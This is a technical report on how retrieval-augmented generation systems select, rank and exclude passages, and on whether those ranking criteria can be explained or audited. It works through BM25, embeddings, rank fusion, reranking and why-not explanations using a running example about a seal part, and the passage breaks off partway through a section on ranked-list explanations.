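# Opacity of retrieval ranking in RAG systems, and whether users can audit what was filtered out

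## How a retrieval system decides what a language model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system first looks up text and a language model then uses it to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar of information-retrieval and language researchers, calls these steps the retrieval phase and the generation phase, with links to the retrieved sources as a likely extra. The technique dates from 2020. A language model alone can use only what it learned in training. With retrieval, it can also use a company's internal files or this morning's web pages, and it can point to where a statement came from. Assistants that search the web use RAG, as do those that organisations build over their own contracts, manuals and support tickets.

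The model receives only a few passages from the collection, pasted into its prompt next to the question. A series of mostly automatic steps selects these passages. Below, the corpus is the whole collection of documents, and the index is a searchable copy of the corpus, cut into passages. The user asks the question, the operator runs the application, and the provider supplies the model or the hosted search tool.

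This report uses one invented example throughout. An employee of a manufacturer asks the company's assistant whether a part called the QX-417 seal has ever failed in cold weather. The index holds 1,200,000 passages, and the employee has permission to read 1,000,000 of them. The retriever, the component that searches the index, returns a candidate list of 1,000 passages. Ten of those go to the model (the read set), and the answer cites four of the ten (the cited set).

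Suppose also that someone had searched the permitted million by hand and found forty passages relevant to the question. Eight of the forty are among the ten the model read. Twenty are near misses, which were on the candidate list but fell below the cutoff, the rank or score at which the system stops. The other twelve never reached the candidate list. Recall, the share of all relevant passages that the system found, is then 70% (28 of 40) for the candidate list and 20% (8 of 40) for the read set. The employee would have little reason to suspect this, since eight of the ten passages behind the answer were relevant and, in a real system, nobody knows how many relevant passages there are.

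### From files to passages

The first exclusions happen before anyone asks a question. As of late November 2026, the documentation for OpenAI's hosted retrieval service lists PDF, Word, PowerPoint, HTML, plain text and various kinds of source code as the file types it can index. Spreadsheets are not on the list. Each file is also limited to 512 MB and five million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the manufacturer keeps its cold-chamber results in a spreadsheet, the system cannot retrieve them, however the question is phrased.

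The system cuts the files it accepts into chunks. OpenAI's API reference, *Vector Stores*, lists a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. A new chunk therefore starts every 400 tokens, so a 4,000-token test report becomes nine chunks, and most of its text appears in two of them.

The overlap protects a sentence that straddles a boundary, but it doesn't preserve longer connections. A report may name the QX-417 in its title and write "the seal" from then on, so the passage on page six describing a crack at minus thirty doesn't contain the part number. Every later stage scores passages rather than whole reports, so this passage is scored without the words that would have linked it to the question.

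### Filters and rewriting

The system next checks permissions. *RAG Authorization*, a guide from the access-control system OpenFGA, warns that if the data contains anything the user shouldn't see, the model will summarise it for them. It recommends checking each candidate against the user's rights and passing on only those the user is allowed to see. Operators can also filter on metadata such as region, language or date. A date rule meant to keep answers current will also remove a relevant failure report from 2019.

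The order of filtering and searching affects how many results a query returns. Elastic, which makes a widely used search engine, distinguishes prefiltering, which applies the rule before the vector search, from postfiltering, which applies it only to the search's top results. Crunchy Data's *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector* gives an example of postfiltering in a PostgreSQL database. If the search takes 40 candidates and the filter matches a tenth of the rows, about four results remain on average, even if the query is set to return ten. The database can search for more candidates, but that setting is off by default.

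In the running example, the permission filter runs before the search, so all 1,000 candidates are passages the employee may read. If the filter ran after the search, about 833 of the 1,000 results would remain, assuming the permitted passages were spread evenly through them. A contractor with access to one passage in a hundred would be left with about ten. OpenAI's attribute filters also run before the semantic search.

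Many systems also rewrite the question before searching. OpenAI offers this as an option, and one of its own examples turns "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" into "primary office building height". The rewrite sensibly shortens the question, but it also changes "main" to "primary", so a keyword search would still match "building" in a document about the main building but would no longer match "main". OpenAI returns the rewritten query with the results, so at least a developer can see it.

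### Two ways of scoring a passage

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives passage d this score for query q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

The sum runs over the terms t of the query. Here f(t,d) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length and L the average length. IDF, inverse document frequency, is a weight for rarity:

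IDF(t) = ln [ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

where N is the number of passages in the index and n the number containing the term. If "QX-417" occurs in 12 of the 1,200,000 passages, its weight is about 11.5. The word "seal", which at this manufacturer might occur in 300,000, gets about 1.4.

The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length affect the score. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026), a large test of combined search methods, used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the defaults of a standard research toolkit. With these values, a term that occurs once in a passage of average length adds its rarity weight to the score. Ten occurrences add about 1.74 times that weight, and the term's contribution never exceeds 1.9 times the weight, however often it is repeated.

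BM25 does not account for synonyms, so a passage about a gasket that cracked in the frost scores zero for a question about seals and cold weather.

Embedding search exists to close that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a neural network trained so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as vectors:

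cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and higher means closer. OpenAI illustrates how it differs from word overlap with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on word overlap but only 28% on cosine similarity. But embeddings are weaker on rare terms and identifiers such as QX-417. Neither score is the probability that a passage is relevant.

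### The search that skips most of the index

Comparing a query with a million vectors one by one is slow, so most large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. The most established method is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026) lists as the default index in Pinecone, Milvus and Elasticsearch. HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance, forming a graph. A search starts at one vector, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and repeats until no neighbour is closer. It computes distances only for the vectors it meets, so it can miss a passage that matches the query better than some of those it returns.

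Engineers measure the loss by the share of the exact top k that the approximate search also returned. They also call this share recall, although it measures agreement with the exact search rather than the relevance of the passages. Crunchy Data notes in its documentation for pgvector, a vector extension for PostgreSQL, that search is exact by default and that the same queries give different results once an operator adds an approximate index.

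How much approximate search harms results is in some dispute. Dimitropoulos lowered the overlap with the exact list from 100% to 40% in question-answering tests and found that the quality of the generated answers barely changed, because the passages retrieved instead were nearly as close to the query as the ones missed. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found no measurable loss from HNSW in the first ten or twenty results. However, storing the vectors in a compressed 8-bit form under the same search settings reduced quality by about 8 to 18%.

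However, averages hide large differences between queries. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) reports that a significant portion of queries fall well above or well below the mean. Dimitropoulos also describes work by Wang and colleagues in which systems with similar average recall produced noticeably different answers, because one of them could do badly on a minority of hard queries.

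Auditing is another reason for caution. A near-equivalent passage may be good enough for the answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the system considered a particular test report.

### Fusion, and how a strong match can lose

Running both kinds of search produces two ranked lists whose scores share no scale. OpenSearch's *Reciprocal rank fusion* gives the example of a BM25 score of 12.4 and a vector similarity of 0.87, which measure different quantities, whereas a rank of 1 marks the top result in either list. Reciprocal rank fusion discards the scores and adds up the ranks:

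RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

with one term for each list in which the passage appears. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced the formula and fixed the 60 after a pilot study.

One passage in the running example is a test log that repeats the part number many times beside columns of temperatures and results. Keyword search ranks it third. It contains little prose for the embedding model to work with, and embedding search ranks it 400th. Another passage, a general note on looking after seals in winter, has a middling rank in both lists.

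| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Sum | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test log | 3 | 400 | 1/63 + 1/460 | 0.0180 |
| Winter maintenance note | 40 | 45 | 1/100 + 1/105 | 0.0195 |

The note ranks above the log, and ten passages like it are enough to push the log out of the top ten. Even if the log had ranked first in the keyword list, its score would have been only 1/61 + 1/460, or about 0.0186, which is still lower than the note's. A passage that one search misses entirely can score at most 1/61, which is less than the score of a passage ranked 61st in both lists.

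This follows from the purpose of the constant. Cormack and colleagues wanted to soften the effect of high rankings by outlier systems. Their pilot combined thirty rankings, so a document that only one system ranked highly was reasonably suspect. With two lists, there is no majority to show which one is the outlier. If the constant were 40, the log would outrank the note, with a score of 0.0255 to 0.0243. The choice between 40 and 60 can therefore decide whether a given document gets read, even though it barely changed the average quality of the rankings in the pilot (0.2138 at 40 and 0.2145 at 60, on a standard measure called mean average precision).

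Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often fusion makes rankings worse. They ran BM25 and several embedding models on seven public test collections, fused the results, and compared the rankings query by query, scoring how high relevant documents appeared in the first ten results. With their main embedding model, reciprocal rank fusion ranked relevant documents lower than embedding search alone on 15 to 33% of queries, depending on the collection, and higher on 12.5 to 70%. The net effect was negative on five of the seven collections.

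A different method, which blends normalised scores and gives embeddings 70% of the weight, beat embedding search on average in every collection but did worse on 8 to 21% of queries. As in the QX-417 case, only keyword search placed anything relevant in its first ten results on some queries, though these made up no more than 7% of any collection's queries. On 87 to 95% of them, the blended method ranked the relevant documents lower than keyword search had.

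Most of this damage was reordering within the top ten. Compared with embedding search alone, blending removed a relevant document from the top ten on 1 to 7% of queries. It rarely removed every relevant document (77 of roughly 13,700 queries). The losses fall disproportionately on documents that match by an exact name or code, which are often the ones someone checking a specific fact needs.

Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed vendors' documentation in September 2026 and found that reciprocal rank fusion was the recommended or only method in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and a component of the LangChain framework. OpenSearch and Weaviate combine normalised scores by default. OpenAI's service lets developers weight the two lists. Doubling the keyword weight in the formula above would put the test log back ahead, with a score of 0.0339 to 0.0295.

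### Reranking, the cutoff and the token budget

A reranker is a slower and usually better model that scores the question and a passage together, whereas embedding search compares separately made summaries of each. Running it on every passage would take too much computation. Microsoft describes it as a second level that reorders a subset of the top first-level results. The open-source server documented in OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration* fetches five times as many passages as it needs, so a request for ten sends fifty to the reranker. If fusion mistakenly ranks the test log 80th, the reranker can't correct the error because the log isn't among those fifty.

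A passage that reaches the reranker may still not benefit. Chauhan and Agarwal tested a strong reranker on all seven collections, and on three of them it improved every kind of first-stage list. On those three, it repaired 71 to 90% of the queries that blending had hurt, but other queries got worse. The overall share of hurt queries fell by a third on one of the three collections and did not fall on the other two.

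The system then applies a cutoff, usually a limit on the number of passages, often written top k. OpenAI returns up to 10 results by default and lets developers raise that to 50. Developers can also set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns in its documentation that a high one may exclude useful passages. According to Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)*, Azure AI Search returns the top 50 results of the fused list by default, and its text search stops after finding 1,000 matches.

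A cutoff excludes lower-ranked documents even when they are about as relevant as the ones above it. Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, give the example of a question about running shoes for which four companies' documents are equally relevant, but the system passes only two to the language model. Because the ranking is deterministic, the same two companies are left out every time.

Passages that survive the cutoff must also fit within a token limit. OGX's configuration allows 4,000 tokens of context, enough for five passages of 800 tokens. OpenAI's older Assistants API, which was shut down on August 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, limited file search to 20 chunks and 16,000 tokens for most models. Twenty chunks of the default 800 tokens reached the token limit exactly. If an operator had raised the chunk size to its maximum of 4,096 tokens, only three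 full chunks would have fit, regardless of the setting for the number of results.

Some systems instead compress the passages by using another model to summarise them or pick out sentences. The language model then reads a shortened version of each passage, which may leave out the line that mattered.

### Where passages drop out

A passage can be excluded at any of these points before it reaches the model. It helps to know which one excluded it first, because each requires a very different fix.

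| Kind of exclusion | Typical cause | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Never indexed | Unsupported file type, failed upload, web page the search engine never crawled | Number unknown, outside the 1,200,000 |
| Barred by a rule | Permission or metadata filter | 200,000 passages |
| Missed by approximate search | The graph walk never reached it, though it would have qualified | Some of the 999,000 permitted passages outside the candidate list |
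| Ranked too low | Weak score, fusion or reranking | The rest of the 999,000, and the 990 near misses |
| Cut or compressed away | Token budget or summarising step | None: all ten passages fit whole |

The excluded set is everything in the corpus that the model did not read. Here it contains 1,199,990 indexed passages, plus whatever was never indexed. The operator wants some of this material excluded. This employee is not allowed to see 200,000 of the indexed passages, however relevant they may be, and the count of forty does not include them.

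Of the relevant passages in the remainder, twenty are among the 990 near misses (about one in 50) and twelve are among the 999,000 passages that never became candidates (about one in 83,000). Approximate search may have missed some of those last twelve, and others may have scored too low. The candidate list doesn't show which of these happened, but an exact search over the same index would.

The six passages that the model read but the answer did not cite belong in none of these rows because they passed every stage. Kim and Diaz treat this as a separate gap, since a passage can be included in the ranking and still go uncited. At least four of the eight relevant passages in the example are in that position, as the answer contains only four citations. Unlike an excluded passage, an uncited one may have shaped the wording of the answer or settled a doubt.

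The answer alone doesn't show whether uncited text reached the model. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the current hosted tool's response includes file citations but omits the search results unless the developer asks for them. An employee who knows of a test log but doesn't find it among the four citations can't tell whether it was one of the six the model received but didn't cite or one of the 1,199,990 the search filtered out.

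## Why a relevance score does not state its criteria

Suppose the operator tells the employee that the test log was a candidate after all, with a fused score of 0.0180, and that the winter maintenance note scored 0.0195. The employee now knows that the log ranked lower, but finding out why is harder, and any of three different obstacles may be in the way.

A provider may withhold a criterion, for instance by boosting recent documents and keeping the boost secret. A criterion may also go unrecorded, as when an operator applies a date filter one week, or a language model writes filter code for a single query, and nobody keeps a copy. Or the system may learn the criterion in training, which adjusts millions or billions of weights until the relevant passages in the training data tend to score above the irrelevant ones. Nobody, including the engineers who ran the training, can put the resulting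 rule into words. Disclosure would reveal a withheld criterion, and better logging would capture an unrecorded one, but a company could publish its weights and log every run and still nobody could state the learned rule.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity, which are deliberate secrecy by companies and governments, technical illiteracy (most people can't read code), and a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises in many dimensions and the way people reason. Secrecy corresponds to criteria that are withheld, and the mismatch to criteria that are learned. Burrell doesn't list missing records. The paper deals largely with classifiers such as spam filters, which an investigator who has the model and the message can run again. A retrieval result also depends on an index that may change every day, so an unrecorded run may be impossible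 to repeat. Technical illiteracy matters less here, since an employee who can't read a technical log can ask someone who can.

The rest of this section is about learned criteria, and it helps to start with a score that has none.

### A score that splits into words

A BM25 score is a sum with one term for each query word, so anyone can see how much each word contributes. Suppose the search uses three words from the employee's question, "QX-417", "seal" and "cold". "Cold" occurs in 60,000 of the 1,200,000 passages, so its rarity weight is about 3.0. With the same constants as before, and ignoring differences in length, three passages score as follows.

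| Passage | QX-417 | seal | cold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test log (part number ten times, "seal" once) | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Winter maintenance note ("seal" three times, "cold" once) | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Page six of the test report ("the seal" twice) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The table shows that the passage on page six, which describes a seal cracking at minus thirty, scored low because it lacks the part number. A single mention would have added about 11.5 points. Under the formula, no passage without the part number can score above about 8.3 on this query, however often it repeats the other two words.

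Elasticsearch's explain request returns this kind of breakdown for a given query and document identifier, even if the search did not return that document. The breakdown explains the document's score but not its position, which also depends on the other passages' scores. Explaining why a particular document was excluded takes more work and is covered in its own section below.

### A score that splits into numbers without names

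A cosine similarity is also a sum, with one term for each dimension of the embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the problem. Give every vector a length of one, so that the cosine is simply the sum of the products:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Test log | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | |
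| Winter maintenance note | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | |
| Query × test log | 4/9 | −2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 (0.44) |
| Query × note | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 (0.89) |

The log seems to have ranked below the note because of dimension 2, where it scored −2/9 and the note scored 4/9. But nobody named dimension 2 or assigned it to temperature, part numbers, or anything else.

The problem goes beyond missing labels, because each dimension's contribution to a score depends on where the axes lie. Rotating all the vectors together until the query lies along the first axis changes no angles, so the log still scores 0.44, the note still scores 0.89, and every search still returns the same passages in the same order. But the query is now (1, 0, 0), so dimension 1 supplies the whole of both scores and dimension 2 supplies nothing. The explanation that dimension 2 gave the log its low score held only for the original axes.

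Someone with access to the model's weights can split the score by word. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz and colleagues (2025) used DecompX, which traces how much of an embedding comes from each word of the text. Multiplying the parts gives a contribution for every pair of query word and document word. One of their heatmaps shows "esteban gomez" in a query failing to match "estevao gomes" in a document. The heatmap resembles the BM25 table, but it describes only one query and one document. Its values must be computed from the network for each new pair, whereas BM25's contributions follow from a formula that holds for every passage in the index. Fayyaz and colleagues used the heatmaps only for a preliminary look, alongside 60 retrieval failures, and then ran experiments to test what they suspected.

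### Rerankers, and language models that give reasons

With an embedding model, the index stores one vector for the test log, which is the same for every question and can be inspected. A typical reranker (a cross-encoder) stores no such summary of the passage. It processes the question and the passage together, and its treatment of each word depends on all the others, so "crack" may affect the score a lot for one question and not at all for another. The score therefore can't be broken down into a sum of separate contributions from each word.

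Some systems instead give the candidates to a general language model and ask it to rank them and explain the ranking. The explanation might be that the winter note ranks first because it discusses seals at low temperature. This states a criterion, but it may not be the one that determined the order. The model generates the explanation by predicting text, as it does for any output, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the computation that ordered the passages. Reasons written after the ranking can't have caused it, and even when the model writes them first, everything else in the prompt can also influence the ranking.

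An operator can partly check whether the stated reasons explain the ranking by shuffling the candidates and asking again. If the new order changes the ranking but the stated reasons are still about low temperature, they left out something that affected the ranking. Reasons that pass this test are still only a hypothesis about the ranker, but they are more useful than a bare number.

### What dense retrievers reward

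If the criteria can't be read from the score, one alternative is to experiment on the ranker. Fayyaz and colleagues did this for dense retrievers, which search by embedding. They started from a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts, such as where a person studied, and the sentence that gives each fact. They built questions from these facts and, for each question, created a pair of documents that differed in one respect. Each experiment used 250 questions.

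The retrievers gave higher scores to a document when:

- the sentence with the answer stood at the beginning and not further down
- the document consisted of that sentence alone, without the rest of the article
- the document spelled a name exactly as the question did ("US" and "US", say, and not "US" and "United States")
- the document repeated the name of the thing in question.

Exact spelling, brevity and early position had the strongest effects. The measure was a paired t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 count as significant. For short names, exact spelling produced a t of 16.6 in a retriever called Dragon+. With 250 pairs, this means the average difference was about as large as the standard deviation of the differences, so the effect was large and consistent. Containing the answer often affected a document's score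 less than these surface features did, and in one retriever, trained without labelled questions, the document with the answer tended to score lower.

Combining the preferences had a much larger effect. In each pair, one document named the subject twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question, while the other contained the answer with four unrelated sentences on each side. All eight retrieval models ranked the document with the answer higher in 8% of pairs or fewer, and Dragon+ did so in only 1.2%, or three pairs out of 250. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers ranked it above the true evidence every time. A language model given the false document did worse than one given no document.

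These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because few real documents surround a fact with eight sentences about something else. Most of the models are also several years old, though the best of the eight, ReasonIR-8B, is more recent and still chose correctly in only 8% of pairs. The experiment does establish the direction of the models' preferences, which put the passage on page six at a disadvantage. That passage calls the part "the seal" and mentions the crack near the end of a long chunk, while the winter note is short and opens with "seals".

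BM25 also scores text higher for repetition and brevity, but it does so by design, and an operator can adjust these effects by changing k₁ and b. It has no bias toward early text because it ignores word order. In dense retrievers, nobody chose any of these three biases. Fayyaz and colleagues cite work by Coelho and colleagues that traced the bias toward early text to an early stage of training and found that further training on a popular search dataset made it worse. No setting removes this bias, so an operator would have to retrain the model or split the documents differently.

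Such preferences apply to all documents, but retrievers can also have blind spots for particular people, products or places. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) investigates these blind spots, which a later section covers.

### Which passages one query can return together

Embeddings raise a further possibility, that a passage loses because of geometry. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether an embedding index can return every possible combination of k passages, given a suitable query. Each combination needs its own query vector, one that scores those k passages above all the rest. Suppose also that the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by a gap of 2γ, so that small errors don't upset the order. Then the query vectors for any two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Draw a ball of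 radius γ around each of them. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n,k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k passages out of n. With a gap of 0.2 and a million passages, returning any ten together requires at least 52 dimensions, returning any hundred requires 425, and returning any thousand requires 3,296.

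That is a minimum, and Weller and colleagues showed that more dimensions are needed in practice. They used no text and let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, requiring only that every pair of documents be retrievable. With 18 dimensions, the optimiser achieved this for 99 documents, although the formula requires only 4 dimensions for about that many. Extending the trend, they estimated that 768 dimensions would be enough for up to about 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 for up to about 250 million.

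How far this explains real failures is disputed, and much depends on how large a gap in score is required between the passages that should be retrieved and the rest. If any positive gap will do, about 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve every possible set of k passages from a corpus of any size, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) confirmed that the requirement grows with k and not with the corpus. It also found that no number of dimensions can guarantee a gap above roughly 1/√k in a large corpus, so a gap of 0.2 for every possible set is impossible once k passes about 25. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of dimensions needed for a gap close to the best possible grows only with the logarithm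 of the corpus size. The number of dimensions is therefore probably not the obstacle when a system retrieves ten passages from a million.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, and embedding models fail it badly. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing a few dozen things the person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair within that group. These are some of the results, as percentages of the correct profiles found:

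| System | In the top 2 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 dimensions) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072 dimensions) | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever (4,096 dimensions) | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per text) | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

The task is easy for a model that can read the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given the 46 relevant profiles and all the queries in a single prompt. Keyword search does well because the words match exactly. In a version of the 46-profile test that used synonyms for the liked things, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most of the embedding models.

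Dimension can't be the whole reason for the low scores. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five dimensions are enough in principle to represent LIMIT's correct answers, since each query has only two. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also notes that the theory doesn't show LIMIT itself to need a large dimension. S and colleagues attribute the low scores to unfamiliar material, because long lists of unrelated likes are rare in training data. After they trained a small embedding model on part of LIMIT, the share of correct profiles that it ranked in its top ten rose from about 1% to 40%, but its recall on an ordinary search test fell from 63% to 38%. Weller and colleagues had tried the same remedy with a different model and different training examples, reached only 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliarity was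 not the problem.

The most useful evidence for an auditor comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept the document vectors fixed in finished indexes for 20 test collections and used the known correct documents to search directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the collections, these vectors achieved at least 95% recall. The vectors that embedding models produced from the query text rarely achieved more than 50% and often achieved less than 25%, even after training on similar queries. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that better training might narrow the gap. But in these collections the document vectors already permitted a good result, and the loss came from the learned step that turns a question into a vector.

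In the QX-417 case, there may well be a point in the embedding space whose nearest neighbours include most of the forty relevant passages, but the employee's question was embedded elsewhere. The scores don't reveal this, because a relevant passage far from a badly placed query gets the same low score as an irrelevant one. An operator who already knew the forty passages could use Wikum and colleagues' calculation to find out whether the index or the query encoder was at fault. The calculation took them two to four hours for collections of up to about 500,000 documents.

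### Reading criteria from inside the model

Experiments on pairs of documents reveal only the preferences someone thought to test. Another line of research looks inside the model for the features it computes. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) starts from the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions because only a few features are active in any one text. Each dimension would then carry parts of many features, which would explain why single dimensions are so hard to interpret.

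A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It converts an embedding into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Researchers label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. If the method works, it restores something like the BM25 table. Write q for the query's embedding, zᵢ for the strength of feature i and wᵢ for its direction. For any passage d,

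q · d = Σ zᵢ (wᵢ · d) + r · d

Each term of the sum except the last belongs to a labeled feature, such as "low temperature". The last term contains r, the part of the query's embedding that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) trained its autoencoder to rebuild embeddings accurately and to preserve the scores between queries and documents. It also changed individual features and ran searches with the altered embeddings. This test matters because a label can fit the texts that activate a feature without describing anything that affects the ranking. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* replaced a retriever's embeddings with the rebuilt versions and scored the search results on three standard test sets to measure what was lost.

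A good average on such a test doesn't guarantee a good result in an individual case. Suppose r accounts for 4% of the query's squared length. Its length is then 0.2, so the unexplained term can add anything from −0.2 to 0.2 to a passage's score. The extremes are unlikely, but scores near a cutoff can differ by thousandths. Every labelled feature could raise the test log's score relative to other passages, and the unlabelled remainder could still keep it out of the top ten.

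For rerankers, researchers have used causal tests. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a passage with and without an extra mention of a query word. They then copy one component's internal values from the first run into the second and check whether the score changes. Path patching extends this to the connections between components, so researchers can trace a signal from the input to the score. *MechIR* (2025) provides a general framework for such experiments on retrieval models.

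*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) applied path patching to a cross-encoder and found that it computes a semantic variant of BM25. Some components count matches, including matches between words with similar meanings, and limit the credit for repetition. Another part of the network stores how rare each word is. This is about as close as anyone has come to extracting a stated criterion from a learned ranker, and it fits the preference for repetition that Fayyaz and colleagues found in other models. But it describes only the main mechanism, which is not enough to calculate the score. One stringent check would be to rank passages using the description alone and count how often the top ten match the cross-encoder's. Where the two lists differ, the description is missing something that affected which passages were selected.

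All these methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to its embeddings. If a provider keeps the model private, nobody outside the company can use them to study the criterion it learned.

### "Every score is logged, so the ranking is transparent"

An operator whose ranking comes under challenge may reply that the system logs every score. The reply is worth taking seriously, since many systems log much less. To get from the log to transparency, though, the operator needs four premises:

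1. The log contains a score for every passage the system could have returned.
2. The scores explain which passages the model read.
3. Each score shows what the system rewarded in the passage.
4. Anyone who knows what the system rewarded can tell whether the ranking was sound.

In the running example, a typical log would hold scores for only the 1,000 candidates, not the other 999,000 passages that the employee had permission to read. For embedding search, the operator can fix this by scoring every passage. Comparing one query with a million vectors of 768 numbers takes about 768 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in roughly a second. Running a reranker over the same million passages would take far more computation, and the spreadsheet that never entered the index would still have no score.

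A passage's score alone also doesn't establish whether the model read it, because the passage's rank depends on its competitors. A score that was high enough last month may be too low today. S and colleagues showed this by adding roughly a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific abstracts. The share of relevant documents in the top ten fell by about 20%, although neither those documents nor their similarity to the queries had changed. To reconstruct an exclusion, the operator also has to log the competing scores, the fusion rule and the cutoff, all of which is feasible.

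The third premise fails for learned ranking. Logging can preserve the 0.44 score, the two embeddings behind it and the model version, which lets an auditor check the arithmetic. But these records don't show whether the log was outranked because it contains little prose, because its temperatures come late in the passage, or for some reason nobody has thought of. They are still valuable, because they let someone test possible reasons by changing the passage, rerunning the same model and comparing the scores.

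Even when users can see the criterion behind a score, they may not know whether it is sound. BM25 gave the passage on page six 1.8 points, and the breakdown shows where all of them came from. But the log doesn't show that the passage was one of the forty the employee needed. Someone would have to open the report and read about the crack to learn that.

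## Explaining why a particular document was left out

Suppose the engineer who wrote page six of the test report hears that the assistant's answer to the employee doesn't mention the cracked seal. The engineer would naturally ask why the assistant missed page six.

Database researchers use the term "why-not question" for asking why a query did not return a particular item. *To not miss the forest for the trees* (2021) defines one as a query, a database and a description of the missing item, where nothing in the query's result fits the description. A ranked search adds a ranker and a cutoff, so the question becomes why passage d is not among the top k results for query q.

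It is easier to explain why a passage was included than why one was left out. Suppose the model reads the ten highest-ranked passages, and the winter maintenance note ranks tenth while the test log ranks eleventh. The note's words explain most of its score, but the log's absence also depends on the ten passages ranked above it. If any one of those had been missing from the index, the model would have read the log.

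A why-not question is also narrower than asking what a ranker tends to score highly. The general biases of dense retrievers don't establish why this particular log was left out, so someone has to test the log itself.

### Missing answers in databases

The database researchers Chapman and Jagadish introduced why-not questions in 2009. Their approach explains why a result is missing by identifying the query step that removed it. *Answering Why-Not Questions on Preference Queries* (Zhian He, 2015) illustrates this with a table of six employees. A query for everyone in the HR department who earns more than Peter returns only Mary. The salary comparison removed Sam, who earns 9,000 to Peter's 10,000, and the department filter removed Henry, who works in IT.

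Exclusions in the early stages of a retrieval system are easy to explain, because a file-type check, permission filter or date rule passes or drops each passage without regard to the others. If a date rule removed a failure report from 2019, naming the rule is a complete explanation.

Later researchers explained a missing item by looking for a repair, a change that would make the item appear. Some looked for the smallest change to the data, which can be hard to find. Comer and Tannen showed in *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* that, for some classes of query, deciding whether any such change exists is as hard as deciding whether the query could ever return anything. Others looked for the smallest change to the query, which makes more sense when the data is correct.

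Ranking needs this kind of answer, because naming the step explains very little. The cutoff removed all 990 near misses in the running example.

### A method for ranked lists

He and Eric Lo worked out a method for queries that score items by a weighted sum of their attributes. In the motivating example, a traveller asks for the top three hotels in Paris and finds a favourite missing. The traveller could ask for more hotels or change the weights. The table uses numbers from a small example in the thesis, treated here as hotels with two attributes, where lower is better.

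| Hotel | Price | Distance | Score at equal weights | Score at 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Favourite | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

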